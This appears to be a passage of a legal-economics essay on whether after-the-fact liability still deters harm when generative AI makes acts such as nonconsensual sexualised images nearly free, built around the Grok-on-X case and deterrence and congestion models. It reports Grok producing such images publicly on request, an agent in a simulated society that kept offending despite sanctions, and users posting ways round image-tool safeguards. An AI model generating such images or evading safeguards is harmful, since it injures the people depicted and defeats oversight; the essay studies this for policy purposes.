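# Liability as a deterrent when AI makes harmful acts almost free

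## What liability after the fact does, and which costs AI removes

Ex post liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished that arises after someone has caused harm or broken a rule. A driver who injures a pedestrian owes damages, and a company that cheats its customers may owe a fine. Liability compensates victims, and it also deters harm because people who expect to pay for the harm they do have a reason not to do it. An ex ante rule is a legal requirement that applies before any harm occurs, such as a licence, an audit or a mandatory safeguard, and a firm can break one without hurting anybody.

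Liability has never had to deter everyone who might do harm, because most harmful acts take time, money or skill, and that alone puts many people off. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code on request, has made many of these acts possible with very little time, money or skill. Violations can then multiply faster than courts, agencies and victims can respond. How well liability still deters people depends on what it needs to work and which of these barriers AI has removed.

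### From four steps to one

Making and spreading a sexualised image of a real person without consent used to take four steps (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*). The maker first had to get a tool, usually a dedicated "nudifier" app or website or a specially trained model. They then had to find and upload photographs of the target, generate the image in private, and post it where other people would see it.

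By early 2026, a user of the social network X could do all of this with one public request to Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users make the request by naming Grok in a public thread. The photograph is often on X already, or the user attaches it. Grok's answer is a public post, so making the image also distributes it.

The act cost is what a violator spends in money, time and skill to commit one violation. Nudifier sites had already made generating the images easy, so Grok on X mainly removed the search for a tool and the gap between making an image and publishing it. In January 2026, X restricted image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers and announced technical limits on editing real people into revealing clothing. In data collected that February and March, Fontana and colleagues still found such images in about 3% of the public conversations where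 Grok produced a picture. A subscription restores some of the cost, but it is a fixed charge, so a second image adds little to what the subscriber spends.

### Effort as a substitute for law

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls costs of this kind latent structural constraints. A fence is an explicit structural constraint, because somebody built it to keep people out. A latent constraint is a by-product of the state of technology. For example, the contents of a closed bag stay private because onlookers can't see through the bag, so no legislature has had to forbid looking. Surden argues that law, markets, social norms and physical structure all regulate conduct by raising its cost.

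The effort a harmful act requires discourages each would-be violator at the moment of acting, so unlike law, it doesn't depend on catching anyone. But a new technology can suddenly remove that effort without any legislature deciding to permit the conduct. Surden observes that such protections tend to enter public debate only once they have begun to erode.

The effort an act takes can block harmless and useful acts as well as harmful ones, so when AI reduces that effort, it helps someone retouching a family photograph as well as an abuser. A law written to replace the lost effort can target only the harmful uses, as Surden recommends, but someone then has to enforce it.

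It is hard to say how much abuse the four steps used to prevent. Online forums where people paid others to make sexual deepfakes existed well before Grok, so the steps did not stop determined people. They presumably stopped idle or impulsive people, who may be the larger group. In *Increasing the Transaction Costs of Harassment*, Hartzog and Selinger (2015) made the related point that when communication at a distance is almost effortless, and sometimes anonymous, online abuse is easy even where laws and site rules forbid it.

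### The kinds of liability

Sanctions after the fact are civil or criminal. In a civil case, a victim or a public body asks a court for damages, a penalty or an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. In a criminal case, a prosecutor seeks a fine or imprisonment and has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same image can lead to both kinds of case.

Where the law forbids the image, someone who asks for it on purpose is liable because of that intent. For firms that meant no harm, the law has two main standards. Under negligence, a defendant pays only for failing to take reasonable care. American courts often explain reasonable care with the Hand formula, from a 1947 case. Under the formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a $1,000 safeguard would have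 prevented a 1-in-100 chance of a $200,000 loss. The expected loss is $2,000, so the defendant should have paid for the safeguard. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was, and the victim does not have to show which precaution was missing.

Whether it is negligent to omit a safeguard depends partly on how widely a product is used. The expected harm from an image tool grows with each use, while the cost of a filter inside the tool may hardly grow at all. *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (McKenna and Hartzog, 2026) points out that the omission becomes negligent once the expected harm exceeds the cost of preventing it. A safeguard that would be excessive for a small product can therefore become a minimum requirement for a large one.

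Enforcement can be public, by prosecutors, regulators and attorneys general, or private, by victims who sue. Private enforcement depends on the victim's budget and priorities rather than an agency's. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) stresses that the cost of complying with an ex ante rule falls first on the firm, whereas under ex post liability the loss falls first on the victim. The victim then has to recover it through proceedings that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. This disadvantages people who can't afford a lawyer and large groups whose members have each lost too little to justify a lawsuit.

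Ex post and ex ante rules differ in when they apply, and both can prevent harm. Damages come after an injury, but a firm that foresees them may install a filter beforehand. In Europe, the Grok affair also involved an ex ante rule, the Digital Services Act. This European Union law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under it in early 2026. A platform can breach that duty even if no depicted person complains.

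### Five links between a violation and a sanction

Liability penalizes a violator only if five things happen in order: someone notices the violation, someone identifies the violator, someone brings a claim, a court or agency decides the claim, and someone collects the sanction.

Victims can fail to notice an injury. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980–81) describes how an injury becomes a legal dispute in three stages, called naming, blaming and claiming. A person has to perceive the experience as an injury, attribute it to somebody's fault, and then demand a remedy from whoever was at fault. The process can stop at any stage. The subject of a Grok image may never see the thread that contains it, and so never pursue a claim.

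The next step is to identify the person responsible. The one-step version makes the act easier but also leaves better evidence, because the public thread shows which account made the request, which a nudifier app used in private would have hidden. But the account doesn't necessarily reveal who was using it. Curl and Rozenshtein note that malicious users can automate anonymous accounts and route their traffic through foreign servers, and that ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within reach of the court.

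Third, someone has to enforce the law. *Cyber-Exploitation and Distributed Enforcement* (Bambauer and Bambauer, 2015) reviewed online abuse eight years before xAI introduced Grok and concluded that "we lack not laws but law enforcement". Police or prosecutors were often indifferent even when victims had clear evidence of a crime, and successful cases were rare enough to make the news. Enforcement was already weak before AI made harmful acts so easy, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming AI for everything.

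The fourth link, the decision, takes judgment as well as time. Three of the researchers in the Grok study separately labelled the same 200 conversations. Their agreement was substantial, but they disagreed about whether some pictures showed a real person and whether some counted as intimate. Consent was even harder to judge. In 57 of the 1,526 cases the researchers confirmed, the user wrote as if they were the person depicted, and the researchers couldn't check whether that was true. A court can demand evidence that researchers can't, but it has to do so case by case.

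The last step is collecting damages, which fails to the extent that the defendant can't pay. Lawyers call a person who can't pay the damages judgment-proof, and the part they can't pay does not deter them. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) combines this failure with an earlier one, the chance that nobody sues, in one economic model. Each weakens the injurer's incentive to take care.

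Because the losses compound, if half of all cases survived each link, only about 3 in 100 would end in a collected sanction. The one-half figure is illustrative, but it shows how a legal system can seem to work reasonably well at every stage and still fail to sanction most violators. Cheap image generation lets violators act faster but does not by itself shorten this chain, because the victim still has to find the image, its maker and a lawyer.

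### Possible defendants and kinds of harm

The possible defendants are the user who typed the request, the platform that carries the result, the business that deploys the AI in a product, and the developer that trained the underlying model. In the Grok case, the last three are closely linked because Musk owns both X and xAI. Elsewhere, they are often separate companies that don't know one another's customers.

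Each party that could be held liable presents a different problem. Users chose to do the harm and could easily have avoided it, but they are hard to find and many can't pay. Platforms are easy to find, but they handle enormous volumes of content and, in the United States, a statute known as Section 230 shields them from much liability for what users post. A deployer knows the setting in which people use its product, which makes its failures easier to judge. It is difficult to prove that a developer's model caused a given harm, because the model may be a general-purpose one that hundreds of other firms have put into applications the developer never saw. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest starting from the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, but they concede that people will disagree about who that is.

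The answer also depends on the harm. Three kinds behave so differently that a verdict on liability for one says little about the others.

- Many small deliberate violations, such as intimate images, spam calls or copied works. Here AI lowers the act cost directly. Each case may be grave for its victim, but it is small beside the expense of a lawsuit.
- Accidents caused by products, such as a diagnostic tool that misses a disease. Nobody is trying to do harm, so there is no act cost to speak of. What matters is whether the firm took care, and the firm is usually known and often solvent.
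- Rare, very large harms, such as an attack on a power grid or the release of a pathogen. AI may lower the skill that a malicious person needs, or the system itself may fail. The damage could exceed anything a defendant owns.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984), a companion to the model above, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. These distinguish the cases here fairly well. Liability is weaker for small deliberate violations, because the injurer might escape suit, and for very large harms, because the injurer might be unable to pay in full. It seems best suited to product accidents, at least before considering the difficulties of proof.

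### When more of the same becomes a different problem

When harmful acts take less money or effort, violations increase. McKenna and Hartzog distinguish "scale is more", where the same kind of harm grows with the amount of activity, from "scale is different", where new kinds of effect appear that were absent at low volume. In one of their examples, a facial recognition system that misidentifies people does more damage the more people it scans. Once cameras everywhere run such systems, people also lose the ability to go unrecognised in public, which is a different kind of harm from the individual mistakes.

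They list four things that scale can alter: who the activity affects, whether new problems emerge, whether the original assumptions about its costs and benefits still hold, and which solutions work. The fourth bears most directly on deterrence. They argue that scale can take some remedies "entirely off the table", and that lawmakers can't assume more enforcement or heavier penalties will bring a proportionate gain. Their example is automated misinformation, against which private lawsuits over individual deceptions "seem futile". Even a class action, in which many victims sue together, only adds up its members' losses and doesn't have to address effects on anyone else. For example, if people stopped posting photographs of themselves for fear of what strangers would do with them, no plaintiff would represent that loss.

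McKenna and Hartzog say that "scale is different" refers to the effects of the activity and not just to the legal response. Yet lawsuits over false posts could become futile through volume alone, even if each post does the same harm as before. This possibility is more worrying for deterrence because it requires only more cases than anyone can process, not a new kind of harm. The claim of futility also rests on reasoning rather than measurements, and it can fail in particular settings. McKenna and Hartzog themselves say that the right response to billions of violations depends on whether 100 people or a million are committing them. In the Grok data, nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. Any court system could handle nine defendants, provided someone can identify them. The other 830 users in the sample, most with a single case each, are much harder to deal with one at a time.

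## The deterrence calculation when an act costs almost nothing

How the law affects those 830 people depends on what each of them expects to gain and lose from one more request. The economist Gary Becker published the standard model of that choice in 1968. In that article, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), he assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from anything else they could do with the same time and resources. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

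Becker recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), that the idea came to him while he was parking. He was late for a student's oral examination, so he compared the price of a car park with the size of a parking fine and his chance of getting one. He parked illegally on the street and was not fined.

### Becker's condition

Let b be what a violator gets from one act, c the act cost, f the sanction and p the probability of having to bear it. A violator who escapes keeps b − c, and one who doesn't escape is left with b − c − f. The average outcome, weighted by probability, is

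(1 − p)(b − c) + p(b − c − f) = b − c − (p × f).

If doing nothing is worth zero, a person is better off acting when **b − c > p × f**, meaning that the gain minus the act cost exceeds the expected sanction. This version assumes that people are neutral about risk, so a 1% chance of losing $1,000 bothers them as much as a certain loss of $10. Becker's own version allows for people who like or dislike risk.

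The gain, b, can include amusement or revenge, because Becker counted "psychic" income as well as money. He also accepted that moral scruples keep many people from committing crimes that would benefit them and that nobody would detect. Those people refrain however easy the act becomes, which is one reason easy tools don't turn everybody into a violator.

### Why the model favours large, rare sanctions

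Raising the probability of punishment, p, is expensive because it requires more spending on police, investigators and judges. Raising a fine costs much less, and the fine itself only moves money from the offender to the state. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, compare a 25% chance of a $4,000 fine with a 10% chance of a $10,000 fine. Both have an expected value of $1,000, but the 10% chance takes much less detection work. A government could keep raising the fine and lowering p until the fine was the largest that offenders could pay and p was very small.

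Becker reached that conclusion for offenders who are neutral about risk or dislike it. But he thought real offenders probably like risk, at least over the usual range of punishments, because they seemed to respond more to a change in p than to an equal percentage change in f. A small chance of a huge fine deters such people less than its expected value suggests, so the best policy for them no longer pushes p towards zero.

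If the chance of detection, p, is fixed, Polinsky and Shavell set the fine at the harm divided by p, a formula they trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. For a harm of $1,000 and a 25% chance of detection, the fine is $4,000. The expected fine then equals the harm, so people go ahead only if their gain exceeds it. In a civil award, the factor 1/p is a damages multiplier, which makes up for the times the violator escapes. Ordinary compensation has no multiplier, so a violator who compensates one victim in a hundred expects to pay only 1% of the harm.

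The formula suits pollution better than abuse, because society wants some of the production that causes pollution. George Stigler, another Chicago economist, objected to counting offenders' gains at all. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), he asked what evidence there was that society places any positive value on the satisfaction someone gets from murder, rape or arson. If the goal is to eliminate an activity, the expected sanction only has to exceed what would-be violators gain from it, minus the cost of the act. That sanction can be well below the harm.

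### A fall in act cost from $50 to $1

Suppose someone can sell an unlawful image for $55, making it takes $50 of work, and 1% of such acts lead to an award of $1,000 against the seller. The seller gains $5 before liability but faces an expected sanction of $10, so the act loses $5 on average.

Now an AI tool cuts the cost of the act to $1. The net gain is $54 and the expected sanction is still $10, so the act pays, even though neither the law nor its enforcement has changed. To deter this seller again, the expected sanction has to exceed $54. That requires p above 5.4% if awards stay at $1,000, or awards above $5,400 if p stays at 1%. The table gives the sanction that equals the seller's gain at different values of p.

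| Chance of a sanction (p) | Sanction needed when the act costs $50 | Sanction needed when the act costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $540 |
| 1% | $500 | $5,400 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $54,000 |
| 0.01% | $50,000 | $540,000 |

Before the tool arrived, each violation cost the seller an average of $60, made up of $50 in effort and $10 in expected liability. If the harm to the person in the image was also $1,000, the award only compensated the victim. A multiplier of 100 would have raised the award to $100,000 and the expected sanction to $1,000, enough to deter the seller with or without the tool. Tools that reduce effort therefore do the most damage where the law was already weak but the effort required hid that weakness. This probably describes most small deliberate violations, given how rarely victims of online abuse won cases even before generative AI.

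### More violators, more acts and a lower p

When an act costs less, people with less to gain from it have reason to commit it. In the example, a violation used to pay only for those who gained more than $60 from it, and it now pays for anyone who gains more than $11. The number of people between those two figures has to be measured, but it could be very large if most would-be violators are idle or impulsive. Raising the expected sanction by $49, from $10 to $59, would return the threshold to $60 and deter them all.

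In general, the expected sanction never has to rise by more than the act cost fell. Since the act cost can't go below zero, the law never has to replace more than the original cost. That is a modest sum for an act that once took $50 of work, but it is hard to produce because when p is 1%, each extra dollar of expected sanction requires an extra $100 of actual sanction.

Society can also restore some of the cost of the act. Stigler listed the cost of committing an offence among the things policy can change, along with penalties and the chance of detection. He gave the example of making genuine banknotes more complicated so that forgers have to spend more. If getting round an image tool's safeguard costs a violator $49, the safeguard deters as much as $49 of expected sanction, and nobody has to catch the violator. But if one user posts a way round it online, the cost for everyone else falls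 back towards $1.

Cheaper acts also let each violator commit more of them. A budget of $1,000 used to buy 20 images and now buys 1,000. This need not weaken deterrence, because if every image carries its own 1% chance of its own award, the thousandth adds as much expected liability as the first. Committing more offences also makes a violator more likely to be convicted at least once. Stigler gives that chance as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of offences and p is the chance of conviction for each. When p is 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 offences and over 99% after 500. He thought the true figure would be higher, because the authorities learn something about an offender's habits from each arrest. A violator who uses a new anonymous account for every act may prevent them from learning this.

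Finally, p may fall, since enforcers who can handle only a fixed number of cases reach a smaller share of violations as the total grows. This could be much worse than the arrival of new violators. As the table shows, the sanction needed to deter the same seller grows tenfold each time p falls to a tenth of its previous value, and it has no upper limit.

### When further acts are free

Volume undermines deterrence when there is a limit to the sanction a violator can face. Stigler gave the example of a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 and so might as well take $5,000. Stigler called the missing element marginal deterrence, the extra sanction for doing more harm. Once violators expect the largest sanction that anyone can impose on them, further violations don't increase the sanction they expect.

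In the seller's case, suppose that the legislature raises the award to $10,000, and that a violator can never pay more than this in total, however many images come to light, because of a statute or a lack of money. Making a single image is now unprofitable even at an act cost of $1, because the expected sanction of $100 exceeds the $54 gain. But somebody who makes 140 images before any case reaches court spends $140, earns a net $7,560 and faces an expected sanction of about $7,550. The strategy is profitable at that number of images or more. The ceiling was already a flaw in the law when each image took $50 of work, but few people could afford to exploit it, because doing so took about 2,000 images and an outlay of $100,000.

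Marginal deterrence, which means discouraging people from doing further harm, conflicts with the argument for large, rare sanctions. A legislature that responds to easy violations by imposing the maximum for the first one has nothing left to add for the hundredth. Polinsky and Shavell note that marginal deterrence arises naturally if the expected sanction equals the harm at every level. A polluter whose waste does $100 of damage per gallon should expect to pay $100 for one gallon and $500 for five. But a schedule that rises this steadily may have to start low, and some people will then find a small violation worthwhile.

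Enforcers can also create marginal deterrence by varying p, the probability of being caught. Polinsky and Shavell suggest putting more police on kidnappings that end in murder than on other kidnappings. For AI-made images, the equivalent would be to search hardest for the heaviest users. That looks feasible where a few accounts commit many of the violations, as on X. But the many people with one violation each would still face about the same small risk.

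### What the evidence says about certainty and severity

In the simple model, doubling the probability of being caught (p) deters as much as doubling the penalty (f). Most of the evidence against this comes from research on policing and prisons. In *Deterrence*, a review of that research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

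Nagin's evidence on severity comes mainly from laws that changed the length of prison sentences for some people and not for others:

- In California, a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People who already had two such convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who had stood trial for a second serious offence but received a lesser conviction. The extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented.
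- In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases against people with felony records, who then faced much longer sentences. Gun homicides showed no apparent response.
- In Florida, offenders face adult courts and heavier penalties from the age of 18. Offending fell only slightly at that birthday, by an amount the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance.

Changes in policing have a larger effect. In a Minneapolis experiment that Nagin describes, police roughly doubled their patrols at randomly selected high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with similar places. For American cities between 1960 and 2010, Chalfin and McCrary estimate an elasticity of about −0.5, meaning that 10% more police goes with about 5% less crime when crimes are weighted by their cost. In *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), their wider survey of the economics research, however,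 they call the overall evidence for deterrence mixed. They find considerable evidence that crime responds to police numbers and to decent legal jobs, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

The policing results do not apply directly to lawsuits. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as sentinels, whose visible presence stops a crime before it starts. He found little evidence that faster responses or better investigations after a crime make arrests more likely. When German forces arrested the whole Danish police in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected, presumably because fraudsters had not been watching for patrols. Someone typing a request to a chatbot is more like a fraudster than a robber. The online equivalent of a sentinel may be a filter that refuses the request, which is not a form of liability.

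A better comparison for liability is another Danish study, which looked at identifying offenders after the fact. When Denmark expanded its DNA database, the offenders added to it became easier to identify if they offended again. Anker, Doleac and Landersø, in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, found that registration cut reoffending within the following year by up to 42%. They estimate that a 1% increase in the probability of detection reduces crime by more than 2%. This large effect came from making it easier to link an act to a name, a step that often fails online. However, these were known offenders whose DNA the state had just taken, so they had an unusually good reason to believe that their risk of being caught had gone up.

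### Risks that people don't notice

People respond to the probability of punishment they perceive, which is often inaccurate. Polinsky and Shavell point out that raising the true probability from 10% to 15% might have little effect for a year or more if people are slow to learn of the change. In *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), the social psychologist Tom Tyler reviewed studies that compare how likely people think punishment is with how they behave. Perceived certainty mattered most, followed by speed and then severity, but the effects were usually weak. In research on drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use.

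Tyler also reports a suggestion by the criminologist Raymond Paternoster that a perceived risk below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. If that is right, the model's answer for the image seller is much too optimistic, because the seller would ignore a p of 5.4%. At 30%, the expected sanction would be $300, more than five times the amount required by the model. The 30% figure is rough and may not carry over from street crime to online abuse. People also tend to overestimate their risk of punishment, so the seller could perceive a true p of 5.4% as much higher.

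Enforcers can exploit people's overestimate of their chance of being caught for a while. Tyler cites a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced the offence until drivers noticed that their chance of arrest was still low. Drunk driving then returned to its old level. A few well-reported cases against people who make sexual deepfakes might work the same way. These people could learn the true odds faster than drivers did, because a tool that works in seconds lets them try many times in an evening and share their experiences.

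The calculation also assumes that whoever is sanctioned minds it, which is less certain when people hand the acts to software. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a penalty. One agent with such instructions can't show how agents behave in general, but the case suggests that deterrence depends on the probability (p) and size (f) of the sanction the agent's owner faces.

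### Raising the sanction when p is tiny

The evidence gives little reason to expect that a very high f would make up for a very low p. Legislatures can raise penalties without hiring anyone, and by the arithmetic in the table, a p of 0.01% calls for a sanction of $540,000 against a seller who makes $54 an image. But according to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government bulletin based on Nagin's work, even draconian punishment is ineffective if offenders see only a slim chance of getting caught.

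Very high sanctions can also reduce p because, as Becker noted, judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment seems excessive. Eighteenth-century England had the death penalty for many lesser crimes but seldom carried it out. If the image award rose from $1,000 to $5,400 but courts found for half as many victims, the expected sanction would be $27, half of what the seller's case requires.

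Courts' mistakes also become more serious. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, clearing the guilty weakens deterrence, and so does punishing the innocent, because obeying the law no longer keeps a person safe. If courts clear 20% of guilty defendants and punish 10% of innocent ones, and guilty and innocent people are equally likely to be taken to court, the threat has only 70% of the force it would have if courts made no mistakes. A wrongly imposed sanction of $540,000 would be ruinous, and courts would surely make mistakes in cases that depend on whether a picture shows a real person or whether that person agreed to it.

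The size of the penalty, f, can still matter. Nagin argues that severity has diminishing returns, so a longer sentence adds little deterrence when sentences are already long, but an increase from a low base can have an effect. In one experiment he describes, people with unpaid court fines became much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent and nearly certain jail term, even a short one. The studies of severity are also mostly about prison, so they provide weaker evidence about money awards against people motivated by profit. Tyler finds that deterrence works better for economically motivated crimes than for expressive or heat-of-the-moment ones. A rise from $1,000 to $5,400 might therefore deter some commercial sellers who think they could be traced. It would probably do much less to deter someone who makes a single image out of spite, and a further rise to $540,000 would add little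 for either, because neither expects to have to pay.

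## What happens when violations outrun enforcement capacity

The calculation so far has treated p, the chance of a sanction, as fixed. But courts and agencies can process only a limited number of cases each month, so p also depends on how many other people are breaking the same rule. If violations double while the number of sanctions stays the same, each violator's chance of a sanction halves, and some people who had been complying lose their reason to comply.

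Economists call this congestion. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) cites several earlier papers that describe it, including Schrag and Scotchmer's *The Self-Reinforcing Nature of Crime* (1997). It happens because enforcement depends mostly on trained staff, whom an agency can't hire at short notice. In Bond and Hagerty's example, a tax inspector has promised to audit every return that claims more than $100,000 in deductions. If unusually many taxpayers claim that much, the inspector can't keep the promise.

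### One set of rules, two stable outcomes

Enforcement capacity, K, is the number of violations that courts, agencies or victims can sanction in a given period, and V is the number of violations that occur in that period. In the simplest model, enforcers sanction every violation until they reach capacity, so the probability of sanction, p, is 1 as long as V is no larger than K. When V exceeds K, they choose cases at random, and **p = K / V**.

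Suppose 1,000 people could each commit one violation a month. Their gains are spread evenly from $0 to $100, so there are 10 people for every dollar. Enforcers can sanction 100 violations a month, and the sanction is $200. As before, people go ahead if their gain exceeds the cost of the act plus the expected sanction.

If the act costs $40, only the 600 people who gain more than $40 would commit it even without any law. If all 600 violate, p is about 17% and the expected sanction is about $33. A violation then pays only for the roughly 267 people who gain more than $73. If those 267 violate the next month, p rises to 37.5% and the expected sanction to $75. A violation then costs $115 on average, which is more than anyone gains. Violations fall to zero whatever their initial number, and zero is the only stable outcome.

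If the cost of the act falls to $0 and all 1,000 people violate, p is 10% and the expected sanction is $20, so 800 of them would violate again. With 800 violators, the expected sanction is $25 and 750 would violate again. The number falls by less each time until it settles at about 724, where p is about 14%, the expected sanction is about $28, and about 72% of people gain more than that.

Zero violations is also still a stable outcome, because a lone violator would be certain to face a $200 sanction for a gain of at most $100. The outcome depends on the starting point. From 250 violations, the number falls to 200 and then to zero. From 300, it climbs to 333, 400, 500 and 600, and eventually reaches 724. Above a tipping point of about 276 violations, or 28% of the population, enforcement is so overstretched that further violation is profitable.

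The exact figures come from a quadratic equation. The number of people willing to violate is 1,000 − 10 × (c + p × f). Above capacity, p × f is 20,000 / V, so violations hold steady when

V² − (1,000 − 10c) × V + 200,000 = 0.

The larger solution is the stable high outcome, and the smaller one is the tipping point. There is no solution when c is above about $10.60.

| Act cost (c) | Violations in the high outcome | Chance of a sanction there (p) | Tipping point |
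|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | No high outcome | – | – |
| $10 | 500 | 20% | 400 |
| $5 | 635 | 16% | 315 |
| $0 | 724 | 14% | 276 |

The last few dollars of effort needed to commit the act deterred more violations than they seemed to. As the cost of the act fell from $40 to $11, a regulator would have seen no violations and might reasonably have concluded that the law was working.

Congestion also magnifies changes within the high outcome. When the act cost falls from $10 to $0, violations rise from 500 to 724. If p had stayed at 20%, they would have risen only to 600. *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions* (Tabarrok, 1997) analyses this feedback in a more general model, where people divide their time between crime and lawful work and p declines smoothly as total crime grows. When one person commits more crime, p falls for everyone else, so they also commit more, which lowers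 p again for the first person. In one version with n people, the first person's final increase in crime is almost twice their initial increase, and the total increase is n times that initial increase.

The multiplier of n is an extreme case because Tabarrok set the feedback at the limit of a condition that guarantees the process settles down. With feedback half as strong, the total increase would be about twice the initial one, however many people there were.

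### How much capacity is enough

To rule out the high outcome, K has to exceed

N × (B − c)² / (4 × f × B),

where N is the number of possible violators and B is the largest gain. With 1,000 possible violators and an act cost of $40, a capacity of more than 45 is enough, so the 100 sanctions a month were more than twice what the law needed. At an act cost of $0, K has to exceed 125.

The required capacity in the formula also grows in proportion to the number of people who could commit the violation. AI can raise that number as well as cut the act cost, because it lets people who lacked the skill take part. With 10,000 possible violators and free acts, K has to exceed 1,250. If K stays at 100, in the high outcome 98% of people violate and p is about 1%, and the tipping point falls to about 2% of the population. Scruples reduce the capacity needed. If 300 of the original 1,000 people would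 never consider the act, a K of 100 is enough to deter the other 700 even when the act is free.

The formula multiplies capacity by the size of the sanction, so in theory raising the sanction above $250 would have the same effect as raising capacity above 125. The evidence that certainty of punishment deters better than severity is a reason to prefer raising capacity.

### The push that starts a wave

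Zero violation stays stable even when the act costs $0, so cheap tools alone don't move this population to the other outcome. That shift requires more than 276 violations in the same month. Releasing a new tool to millions of people on one day could cause that many, especially if many of them try it before thinking about the law.

Which outcome occurs also depends on what people expect of one another. Baker and Miceli (2024), in *Multiple Equilibria and Equilibrium Selection in the Crime Commission Game*, compare several ways of predicting it. Payoff dominance selects the outcome the players prefer, which for would-be violators is the one with many violations. Risk dominance selects the outcome that is safer for a player who is unsure what the others will do. The global games approach gives each player slightly different information about the situation, which can leave only one possible outcome.

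Uncertainty about how many others will violate can be enough to push violations past the tipping point. Suppose that people in the example treat every total from 0 to 1,000 as equally likely. On average they expect a p of about 33% and a sanction of about $66. About 340 people gain more than that from a free act, which is past the tipping point, so violations climb to 724. If the act cost $5, about 290 people would start, which is below the tipping point of 315, and violations would fall back.

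So far, the example has assumed that enforcers below capacity catch every violator. In practice, victims don't notice some violations, and enforcers can't identify some violators, however much time they have. Suppose that enforcers with time to spare could still sanction only 30% of violations. If the act costs $40, this is just enough to deter everyone, since the expected sanction of $60 brings the total to $100. When the act is free, 400 people gain more than $60. To keep p at 30%, enforcers would have to sanction 120 of them, but they can sanction only 100, so p falls and violations climb to 724 without any push.

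Tabarrok contrasts his model with an earlier one by Raj Sah, in which people don't know the true probability of punishment and estimate it from the crime they see. Each unpunished violation they see lowers the risk they perceive, even if enforcers have capacity to spare. This effect would apply to Grok's public threads on X.

An enforcer that waits can also lose its ability to deter. Jehiel and Leduc (2026), in *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests*, model a protest that people join one by one while a government decides when to crack down. Once the protest is large enough, punishment no longer deters anyone because there is safety in numbers. The government has a reason to hold off while the threat still works. If activists can't see clearly how many others have joined, it may wait even longer to keep them uncertain, and the protest can grow past the point at which punishment deters.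 A regulator that waits to see whether a new tool is a serious problem could let violations grow in a similar way, even if it isn't delaying strategically.

Reducing violations after they have surged takes more enforcement than preventing the surge. In the example, 100 sanctions a month can hold violations at zero even when the act is free, but once 724 people are violating, enforcers need more than 125 a month to bring violations back down. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) finds the same asymmetry for fines, in a model where social norms also influence behaviour. In that model, a government can cut the fine several times with little effect until it crosses a critical value and crime jumps. Restoring the fine to that value doesn't bring crime back down, because compliance returns only above a second, higher value.

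This asymmetry also means that a temporary effort can have a lasting effect. When Indiana's governor sent state troopers into the city of Gary, critics objected that crime would return once the troopers left. Tabarrok replied that the critics were assuming crime could settle at only one level. If there were two, a short deployment might move the city to the lower one, and crime might stay there. He didn't report what happened in Gary afterwards.

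### Warning a few people at a time

An enforcer that cannot afford more capacity can still change who faces the risk. In the high-violation outcome, spreading 100 sanctions randomly over 724 violators gives each a probability of sanction (p) of only about 14%. In *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) propose concentrating sanctions on some offenders first, then moving on to others as the first group complies.

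In the worked example, enforcers could warn 100 named people that any violation by them will be handled before all other cases. Each of the 100 would then face a certain $200 sanction for a violation, so all of them comply, and the enforcers still have their 100 sanctions to use. They can then warn a second hundred, and a third. Once they have warned more than 200 people, fewer than 800 remain, and 100 sanctions are enough to rule out the high-violation outcome in a group that size. Violations therefore collapse among people who never received a warning.

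Kleiman and Kilmer also point out that a higher chance of punishment can mean less punishment in total. In the example, the high-violation outcome involves 100 sanctions a month and the low-violation outcome involves none. In practice, some people would test the threat, and the enforcer would have to punish them promptly or lose the deterrent effect.

Deterring people with personal warnings requires knowing who they are and where to find them. The approach suits probation because officers know exactly whom they are supervising, but someone with many anonymous accounts can ignore a warning to any one of them. The warning also has to reach people and sound credible. According to *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a review of policing programmes built on explicit personal warnings, the threat works partly as advertising.

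Insurance fraud seems more comparable to online abuse than street crime does, since insurers have a name and a file for each claimant. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* recommends concentrated enforcement against insurance fraud and cites research by Blais and Bacher in which a written reminder of the possible sanctions changed claimants' behaviour. Platforms could send similar warnings to account holders, and X could start with its heaviest users.

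### Lighter penalties for lesser violations

Bond and Hagerty show that marginal deterrence is more valuable during a crime wave. In their model, two people each choose between no crime, moderate crime and severe crime. The enforcer sees an imperfect signal of what each has done, can investigate only one, and picks the one who looks worse.

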